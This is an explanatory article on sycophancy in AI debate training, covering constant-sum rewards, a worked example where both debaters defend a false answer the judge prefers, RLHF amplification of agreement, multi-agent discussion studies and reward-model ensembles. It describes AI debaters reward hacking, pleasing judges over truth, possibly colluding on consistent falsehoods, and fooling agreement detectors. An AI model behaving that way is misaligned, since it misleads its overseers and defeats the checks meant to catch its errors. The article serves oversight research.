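# Defences against sycophancy in AI debate: different reward models, rewards for factual challenge, and checks against ground truth

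## What does it mean for both sides of an AI debate to be sycophantic?

In AI debate, two models argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides which made the better case. The judge is a person or another model, usually a weaker one. Debate is meant for supervising AI on questions the judge could not settle reliably alone. When developers train models by debate, the verdict determines the debaters' reward, so training makes whatever won more likely. A debater that gains by finding a mistake should point out mistakes the judge would have missed.

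Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing someone at the expense of the truth. Debate can counter it by giving the sycophantic debater an opponent, but only if that opponent behaves differently. If both debaters have learned to say what the judge likes to hear, they can settle on the same wrong answer, and then neither has a reason to point out the mistake. Correlated sycophancy is sycophancy that leads several debaters to the same error, so that none of them exposes it.

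### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of the game. Two agents see the same question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports at the start and only has to follow the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing.

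Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hoped training would settle at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also had a theoretical reason for optimism. A judge limited to quick computation can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single unopposed argument, but with perfectly played debate it can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

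In their one experiment, Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits and a judge that saw only six pixels of each. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. But the experimenters had assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, so the 88.9% measures how often an honest debater beats a liar. The experiment didn't test how often debates would pair a true answer with a false one if the debaters chose their own answers. The proposal does let them choose, which Irving and colleagues considered a strength because neither debater is then assigned to fool the human.

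Later experiments often assign debaters opposite sides instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tried both arrangements. In its "open debate", one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose that answer.

In practice the reward is often a share of votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer to solve mathematics problems and a critic to examine the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so this is a constant-sum reward. It is strategically the same as a zero-sum game, because subtracting 0.5 from every payoff makes the totals zero without changing the order of the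 payoffs, which is all a player's choice depends on.

"Debate" also has a second meaning in the research literature. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judge-mediated debate from multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and usually take a majority vote. Some multi-agent systems add a judge model, but the aim is a better answer to the question at hand, and typically no model is trained on the outcome. Such experiments are good evidence of how existing models treat each other, but weak evidence of what a debate reward would teach them. The same caution applies to many experiments that do have a judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024), for example, did not train debaters, and they point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once debaters have converged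 in training on the judge's signal.

### Where the reward comes from

A preference reward measures how much somebody likes an answer. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people's choices can also reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views.

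Human judges are slow and expensive, so a model often judges instead. Its verdict on the answer, or on the whole debate, serves as the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It works for almost any task, but the model being trained can learn the judge's blind spots along with the task.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one, runs tests on code, or passes a proof to a proof checker. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but an incomplete check can pass work that fails the intended task, and many questions have no check.

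Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues (2026) list sycophancy among the behaviours it produces. A debate verdict is also open to reward hacking because it is a preference reward. However much the debaters argue about facts, the judge rewards the side that he or she finds convincing.

### Pleasing the judge and pleasing the opponent

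A debater can be sycophantic towards the judge or towards the other debater. Research on sycophancy in debates mostly concerns the other debater, because most of it studies multi-agent systems. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it as excessive agreement with another agent that undermines the agent's assigned task. In their example, a model abandons its correct answer to a common-sense question to match its partner's wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this behaviour largely to RLHF, which in effect penalises confrontation and dissent.

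Yao and colleagues extend the definition to judges. A sycophantic judge model agrees with whichever debater sounds polished or confident, even when that debater is wrong. This also affects the debaters, because they learn from the judge what to imitate.

Under a constant-sum reward, a debater that abandons a good answer to defer to its opponent gives that opponent part of its own reward. Because the total never changes, no deal can leave both debaters better off. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance and the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent and false.

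In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose together. They used this rule only to test judges, where it does no harm. If debaters were trained under the same rule and rewarded according to the judge's verdict, the motive for sycophancy could easily return, because both would gain by agreeing on whatever the judge already believed.

A constant-sum reward removes the motive for pleasing the opponent. A model may keep the habit from earlier training for a while, but it is penalised whenever a needless concession loses it the debate. The reward doesn't discourage sycophancy towards the judge in the same way. The judge's opinion is the only source of reward for either side, and a debater that caters to it gains exactly what its opponent loses, so competition, if anything, strengthens the motive to please the judge.

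### Why both debaters choose the false answer

Suppose the judge has written a business plan and asks whether its sales forecast is sound. The forecast counts returning customers twice, so the true answer, T, is that it is unsound. The answer the judge would welcome, F, is that it is sound. Two equally skilled debaters each choose which answer to defend. If one defends T and the other defends F, T's defender wins only 45% of the time, even after explaining the double counting as well as anyone could. Its expected reward is 0.45, and F's defender's is 0.55. If both defend the same answer, each has an expected reward of 0.5.

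The table gives one debater's expected reward for each choice, first with this judge and then with a judge who sides with T's defender 60% of the time.

| Judge | Opponent defends | Reward for defending T | Reward for defending F | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards F | T | 0.50 | 0.55 | F |
| Leans towards F | F | 0.45 | 0.50 | F |
| Leans towards T | T | 0.50 | 0.40 | T |
| Leans towards T | F | 0.60 | 0.50 | T |

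With the first judge, defending F earns a debater 0.05 more than defending T, whatever the opponent does, so both debaters defend F and neither mentions the double counting. With the second judge, defending T earns 0.10 more, so both defend T. In general, if T's defender beats F's with probability *p*, choosing T instead of F changes a debater's reward by *p* − 0.5, regardless of the opponent's choice. Both debaters therefore defend T when *p* is above one half and F when it is below.

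This can happen without the debaters conspiring. They earn 0.5 each whether they both defend F or both defend T, so they gain nothing jointly from the shared lie. They keep defending F because whichever one switches to T first drops to 0.45. The debate may even look healthy from outside, since the two can argue hard over whose case for the forecast is better and each win half the verdicts. The error also persists after the debate. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained model can state its answer without debating, and here that answer would be F.

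A gap of 0.05 is invisible in a single debate, because a win-or-lose verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5. But the average of 10,000 verdicts has a standard error of 0.005, a tenth of the gap, so training can pick up a bias of this size if it recurs across similar questions. Debaters that share weights are even more likely to give the same answer. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same network for both debaters to keep them equally strong, but then whatever one has learned about the judge, the other has learned too.

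Kovařík and Carey (2019) formalise this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. If both debaters argue as well as possible once they have chosen their answers, each pair of answers has a fixed expected payoff, and choosing answers becomes a symmetric zero-sum game with a payoff table like the one above. They propose rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that measure, the first judge's debate fails on this question, even though the judge would side with the truth in 45% of the debates where anyone defended it.

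The digit experiment contains similar cases. The liar won on about one image in nine, often by passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. On those images, two debaters free to choose their answers would both have done best by naming the wrong digit.

### Which way do real judges lean?

The 0.45 in the example is T's share after the best available rebuttal, so a debate can teach the judge a good deal and still reward the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides of unfamiliar scientific and technical questions, and asked judges for their view before and after the debate. Human judges' average accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, crossing the halfway mark.

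Weaker models did worse when the researchers gave them a false belief about the topic beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.1% correct to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but the truth still lost about four times in five, so a debater would still win more often by arguing against it. These figures probably exaggerate how much a model judge would ordinarily resist correction. The prompt that gave the judge the false belief also told it to answer from that perspective, so some of the resistance may be obedience to the prompt. The human average can also mislead, because a debater picks its answer question by question. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time overall can still teach a debater to defend F on the topics where that judge is reliably wrong.

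Style can also affect which side wins. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, some of which gave one side a rhetorical advantage such as jargon or padding. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the advantage, whether or not that side was right. If only F's defender used such an advantage, a shift of that size would lower the truth's chance of winning from 0.55 to roughly 0.46.

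Random mistakes by the judge are much less dangerous than a consistent bias. If coin flips replace a fraction *e* of the verdicts, T's chance of winning changes from *p* to (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2. This is closer to one half but on the same side of it, so the better choice stays the same. Only an error that favours F can reverse it. Asking the same judge many times averages out the random mistakes but not the bias.

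People who work on debate have known about this weakness since the 2018 proposal, which discussed whether any argument would move a judge who starts out believing the false answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One of its key assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. The business plan is an example of the problem covered in the UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, where people are consistently wrong on some small share of questions and nobody knows which.

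### Three places to intervene

Developers could train the two debaters on different reward models. A debater whose reward model gives T 0.6 will then defend T while the other defends F, so the debate includes both answers. Developers could also reward a debater for challenging false claims. This raises the 0.45 that a lone defender of T receives against F, and a bonus of more than 0.05 gives a debater a reason to defend T even when the other defends F. A third option is to add checkable ground truth to the preference reward, which shifts the 0.45 and 0.55 in favour of the correct answer, at least on questions where the answer can be checked.

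## Where does the shared sycophancy come from, and how often does it spoil a debate?

Developers usually build debaters from chat models already trained on people's preferences. A debater can therefore be sycophantic before its first debate, and two debaters can be sycophantic in the same way.

### What people and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful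 responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, comparing its scores for a response that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing response scored higher 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model. The test therefore shows how well skilled flattery can do, which is what matters for debaters trained to persuade.

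Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also compared the agreeing responses with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the selected responses repeated fewer mistakes and were less swayed by the answers users suggested. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contribute.

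### When does optimisation increase agreement?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why RLHF can either increase or reduce sycophancy. It considers prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and defines a model's sycophancy as the average probability that its response endorses the false belief.

In its idealised form, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(*βr*) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the response's score from the reward model, and *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreement and this multiplier have a positive covariance, averaged suitably over the prompts. For a single prompt where every response either agrees or corrects, the change in the probability of agreeing is

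*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *p* is the original probability of agreeing, *m*₁ is the average multiplier of the agreeing responses, *m*₀ is the average multiplier of the correcting ones, and *Z* is the average over all responses.

In the business plan example, suppose the original model calls the double-counted forecast sound 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every such response 0.5 higher than every correction. With *β* = 1, the model calls the forecast sound 41% of the time. This rises to 66% with *β* = 3 and 98% with *β* = 10. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), the same light pressure changes a confident model much less. If the model originally called the forecast sound 1% of the time, *β* = 1 would raise that only to about 1.6%.

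When optimisation is light, only average scores matter, so agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 99 in 100 agreeing responses score 0 and the other scores 5. Agreeing responses average only 0.05, so very light optimisation reduces agreement. But at *β* = 1 the one high-scoring response has a multiplier of about 148, and agreement increases. So a few very persuasive sycophantic responses can matter more than many clumsy ones.

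Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. This fits the mixed results from 2023, since the overall effect depends on which prompts developers use and how the model initially answers them.

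The theory traces the reward model's preference to the people who compared the responses. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing one, then average over pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' choices exactly, it favours agreement on average whenever this average is positive. The average can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs, because it also depends on how strong their preferences are. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, and the reward model favours correction.

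Raters may prefer a response that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared false beliefs make sycophancy worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They haven't tested this, but the judge in the business plan example is in that position.

### Could developers subtract the agreement?

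Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt:

*λ* = max(0, (1/*β*) log(*m*₁/*m*₀))

In the business plan example this is 0.5, the advantage that the reward model gave to agreement. Subtracting it returns the model to calling the forecast sound 30% of the time. Of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

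The correction only prevents an increase, so the original 30% remains. It also needs a detector of agreement, which a model could learn to fool during training, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. A larger problem for debate is that the penalty applies only to prompts containing a false belief, so someone has to know that the forecast is unsound before penalising a debater for calling it sound. Penalising all agreement would discourage models from agreeing with people who are right.

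Developers could still apply the penalty to training questions with known answers and hope that the model becomes less sycophantic on other questions too. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not test it in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when they used the reward to select among sampled responses.

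### Why debaters inherit the same tilt

Two debaters with the same weights have the same probability of giving each answer to a prompt, but random sampling can still make them disagree. If each independently calls the forecast sound 66% of the time, as in the example with *β* = 3, both call it sound in 43% of debates, both call it unsound in 12%, and they disagree in 45%. With *β* = 10, both call it sound in about 97% of debates and they disagree in 3%. The reward model's preference for agreement is the same in both cases, but stronger optimisation removes most of the disagreement that sampling produced.

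Debaters with different weights can learn the same sycophancy from shared preference data. In theory, with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model, a response's score depends only on the raters' choices. For any pair of responses where one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, two reward models trained on the same choices would then give the agreeing response the same advantage. The debaters could still differ in how readily they agreed before RLHF, and real reward models trained on limited data also differ somewhat.

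A model trained to agree with users may also agree with the other models in a multi-agent debate, because their answers typically appear in its prompt as advice.

### How much do discussions suffer?

No single rate describes how often sycophancy spoils debates, because the studies measure different things. All of them use questions with known answers and models not trained to debate.

Yao and colleagues studied debates in which the debaters initially disagreed and at least one was right. They called it disagreement collapse when the group then failed to agree on the right answer. After five rounds on common-sense questions, disagreement collapse occurred in 82% of these debates between two copies of Qwen3-32B and 86% between two copies of Llama 3.3-70B. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, both rates were about 62%.

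Collapse lowers accuracy less than one would expect from these rates. They include pairs that still disagreed at the end and leave out the many questions on which the models agreed from the start. On MMLU Pro, collapse affected roughly a tenth of all questions. The two Qwen copies answered 66.6% of all questions correctly, almost the same as one copy alone. On the common-sense questions, their accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.6%.

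Adding a Qwen judge reduced the collapse rate on common-sense questions to about 41% for both pairs. Part of that reduction is automatic, because a judge can't leave the disagreement unresolved. Picking randomly between the two original answers would fail half the time, so the judge did only slightly better than chance.

Yao and colleagues also told debaters how agreeable to be, on a scale from 1 ("troublemaker") to 8 ("peacemaker"). The two Qwen copies did worst on common-sense questions when both were peacemakers, but accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all 45 combinations, and differences that small could easily be noise. The largest effect was 5.9 points, for Llama debating Qwen on MMLU Pro. The best settings often paired a more agreeable debater with a less agreeable one, although two troublemakers did best when Llama and Qwen debated common-sense questions.

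Telling the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference. These instructions changed only the judge's general manner, so we can infer little from this about a judge who leans towards a particular false answer.

Discussion did more damage in some of the experiments in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025). The researchers put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, all ten groups became less accurate, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. On school mathematics, six of the ten improved. Accuracy could fall even when the stronger model was in the majority. A group of two Llamas and one Mistral, the weaker model, lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each of the study's three tasks.

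During these discussions, more answers changed from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct. Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with it, and they resisted less in the second round than in the first.

Comparing votes before and after discussion doesn't show how accurate the models could have become by revising their answers alone. *The Cost of Consensus* tested this with teams of ten copies of the same small model. In the debate condition, every copy saw the other nine copies' answers and reasoning, revised its own answer twice, and then voted. In one control, the copies revised their answers without seeing the others'. In another, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the teams' accuracy after the final vote, in per cent.

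| Model | Task | Revising alone | Seeing unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mathematics | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Academic subjects | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Academic subjects | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Academic subjects | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

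Debate did worse than revising alone in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write. On the academic questions, a single copy of Qwen with room for a longer answer matched the 66.7% scored by the team revising alone, using 619 tokens per question compared with the debating team's 17,401. *ConsensAgent* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) also links sycophancy to greater use of computation, because models that echo one another can need extra rounds to reach a consensus. To counter this, it refines the prompts as the discussion proceeds.

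### Is changing an answer sycophantic?

Changing an answer after hearing other people disagree is often sensible. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and has two equally accurate peers whose mistakes are independent of its own and of each other's. If both peers disagree with it, its original answer has only a 40% chance of being right, so it should switch, even though it will give up a correct answer in 40% of these cases. If the two peers always make the same mistakes, however, the second peer adds no information, and the model's original answer has a 50% chance of being right.

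This makes some of the evidence ambiguous, because a model that reasons well would also be most likely to switch when nobody agrees with it. But such a model should gain more correct answers by switching than it loses, and Wynn and colleagues found the opposite. Their models gave the other models' answers too much weight. Sycophancy could cause that, but so could overestimating how accurate or independent the other models are.

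Wynn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a prompt that promised models a reward for a correct answer and nothing for an incorrect one. The prompt did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that models abandoned, and in many cases the number increased. If the models had switched only because they thought their task was to agree, the new instruction should have helped. The experiment doesn't show that a real reward would fail, because the models were only promised a reward in the prompt and were not trained with one.

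Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score how much each debater echoed others without reasoning of its own. Across their common-sense experiments, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. The two measures overlap, however, because the researchers told GPT-5-mini to look for debaters that changed their responses to match others, and a debater that abandons a correct answer has often done that.

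*The Cost of Consensus* compared debate between copies of Qwen2.5-7B with a control in which the copies revised their answers alone. On mathematics problems, they abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers from one round to the next during debate and 6.2% when revising alone, so most of these changes had little to do with pressure from other copies. During debate, they also corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers.

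Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct mathematics answers during debate, but sycophancy doesn't explain this well. Its copies agreed with one another less after debating than after revising alone. Adding unrelated reasoning also reduced the team's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, which is more than half the total loss under debate. The extra text seems to have caused much of the problem by confusing the model.

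*The Cost of Consensus* reports that models adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time and calls this "modal sycophancy". It defines sycophancy as a model abandoning its own reasoning, but the rate appears to include every model that ends up matching the majority. When copies of a model saw reasoning about unrelated four-option questions, the rate was still about 25%, roughly what chance would produce. In a preliminary test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 95.4% even though the copies abandoned none of their correct answers.

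The 32B model was still less accurate after debate (58.6%) than after revising alone (63.0%). At least one of the ten copies finished with the right answer on 70.0% of problems when they revised alone, but on only 59.9% after debate. The copies settled on a shared answer and found fewer new correct ones, so a common error could survive even though they didn't talk one another out of correct answers.

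In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for sycophancy towards a user. They asked each model a question neutrally, then again with the user endorsing a wrong answer. Their strictest measures counted agreement as sycophantic only if the model had originally given a different answer from the user's. This separates deference from ignorance, although it can't show why a model deferred.

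Six models from the Qwen and Llama families then discussed whether the user was right. Without further information, their accuracy fell as the discussion went on. When Kasprova and colleagues gave each model a ranking of how sycophantic the others were, the majority's final accuracy rose by 10.5 points. Real rankings also did better than random ones, so the gain didn't come just from raising the subject of sycophancy. But the user was wrong in every case, so any increase in disagreement with the user counted as greater accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the rankings would also make models reject users who were right.

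### From discussion to debate training

These figures describe how models behave before debate training. A constant-sum reward penalises needless concessions, so training with one may lower the collapse rates seen in friendly discussions, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

Shared sycophancy can slow training even with a good judge. With the earlier judge who leans towards the truth, both debaters should learn to defend the true answer, but only if training includes enough debates in which one of them defends it against the false answer. In the example with *β* = 10, the debaters choose different answers in only 3% of debates, and the rest provide almost no evidence that the truth would have won. Assigning the debaters opposite sides avoids this shortage.

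If the judge shares the original reward model's bias, training creates no incentive to remove it, because both favour the same answer. A person's bias can come from what they already believe about the question or from what they expect of an AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of expectations about AI in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

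Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still slightly below what they would have achieved by always accepting its answer. They had some ability to recognise its mistakes, but not enough to stop them from moving towards its wrong answers. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

This experiment measured deference to a model, and no debaters competed for the participants' approval. But it found a tendency that debaters could exploit by defending whatever answer the judge expects a capable AI to give.

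Before the conversation, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options, which resembles a very short debate. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online. These participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

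## Do different reward models make different mistakes?

Training two debaters on different reward models can help only where one reward model is right and the other is wrong. Most evidence on how often this happens comes from a simpler setup, in which several scorers (reward models or model judges) rate the same answer and a program averages their scores.

### How much does averaging help?

Suppose *J* scorers rate an answer, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Across the possible answers to a question, each scorer's errors average zero and have variance *s*², and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is *r*. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of *J* variances of *s*² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances averaging *rs*². Dividing the sum by *J* divides its variance by *J*²:

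variance of the average error = (*Js*² + *J*(*J* − 1)*rs*²) / *J*² = *s*²(1/*J* + *r*(*J* − 1)/*J*)

If the errors are uncorrelated, this is *s*²/*J*, and every extra scorer helps. If *r* = 1, it stays at *s*² however many scorers there are. In between, the *J* scorers are worth a smaller number of uncorrelated ones:

effective number of scorers = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.6, two scorers are worth 1.25 independent ones, and five are worth about 1.47. No number of scorers can be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

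This correlation arises, for example, if every scorer's error is the sum of a shared error, which is the same for all scorers and has variance *rs*², and a separate error, which is each scorer's own and has variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging shrinks the separate errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. If all the scorers overrate the same flattering answers, that overrating is part of the shared error.

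### Can disagreement reveal the shared error?

Disagreement between scorers may not reliably show when their scores are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) defines disagreement as the variance of the scores around their average for a given answer. If the scorers use the same scale and have no fixed differences on a question, the expected disagreement is *s*²(1 − *r*)(*J* − 1)/*J*. The table gives the results for *r* = 0.6, with both variances as multiples of *s*².

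| Scorers | Effective number | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, so disagreement between the reward models measures exactly the part of the error that averaging removes, not the part that remains.

More sophisticated statistics can't overcome this without further assumptions. In the business plan example, suppose three reward models score "the forecast is sound" above "the forecast is unsound" by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The first answer could be better by 0.5, with reward model errors of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, or worse by 0.5, with errors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Both explanations produce the same three scores, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally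 that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

Measuring the shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the group of scorers. Researchers often use a stronger judge as the reference, but the judge's own mistakes can look like errors the scorers share. If the judge overrates an answer by 1, every scorer appears to underrate it by 1. Two references can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors. An exact verifier avoids the problem on questions that have one.

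### What does harder search do?

A small error shared by several scorers may do little harm when they rate ordinary answers. But training and sampling select answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorers overrate it.

Afrin and Shihab analyse a generator that samples *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance *v*, where *v* is the variance of the average error. Leaving aside any offset that applies equally to all answers, the scorers then overrate the chosen answer by an expected amount of at most

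√(2*v* log *K*)

With *s* = 1 and *K* = 32, this limit is 2.63 for one scorer and 2.17 for five scorers with *r* = 0.6. If the generator samples about 160 answers instead of 32, the limit for the five scorers rises to 2.63, which cancels the improvement. These are upper limits, but the largest error among *K* answers grows at this rate when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

The formula also covers a generator that learns from earlier scores, if the errors on its new answers still satisfy the assumption. It doesn't cover training that moves the generator towards answers where the scorers are less reliable. Debate training could easily do this, since debaters are rewarded for whatever persuades the judge.

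Afrin and Shihab also measured the effective number for four real reward models from three model families. It was 1.56 on answers from one generator and 1.49 on answers from another. When they selected the best-scoring of 32 answers, using all four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% and 46%, but reduced its shortfall in quality from the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. They used another learned judge as the reference for quality, and its own mistakes would count as error shared by the reward models, so the true effective number could be somewhat higher than 1.5.

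A second audit used school mathematics problems with known answers. Choosing answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one of the models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The average picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 samples. Afrin and Shihab also tried taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, and weighting the reward models by how their errors varied together. Each of these rules picked a correct answer on 13 problems, but none was reliably better than the plain average.

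These experiments were small. The generators were SmolLM2-360M and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the first audit had only 200 test prompts. SmolLM2 got about 3% of its answers right on the mathematics problems, so the scorers rarely had many correct answers to choose from. The figure of 1.5 might depend on the size of the models, though the formulas don't.

### Does it matter how the reward models differ?

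Two studies from 2023 tested whether ensembles, or groups of reward models, could prevent reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data from the same pretrained model. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, first to label the training data and later to measure the quality of the chosen answers.

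When Coste and colleagues chose the best-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of five reward models improved final quality by about 30% over single reward models. When they flipped a random quarter of the training labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, choosing the answer with the highest average score eventually gave worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed, prevented this.

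Flipped labels and random seeds cause different reward models to make different mistakes, and conservative rules catch an answer that only some of the models overrate. But the experiment couldn't detect a bias in the raters, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final measure of quality. If the gold model had overrated flattering answers, the experiment would have counted them as good.

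In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers that another reward model had selected, especially when their pretraining differed. On two of the three tasks, reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

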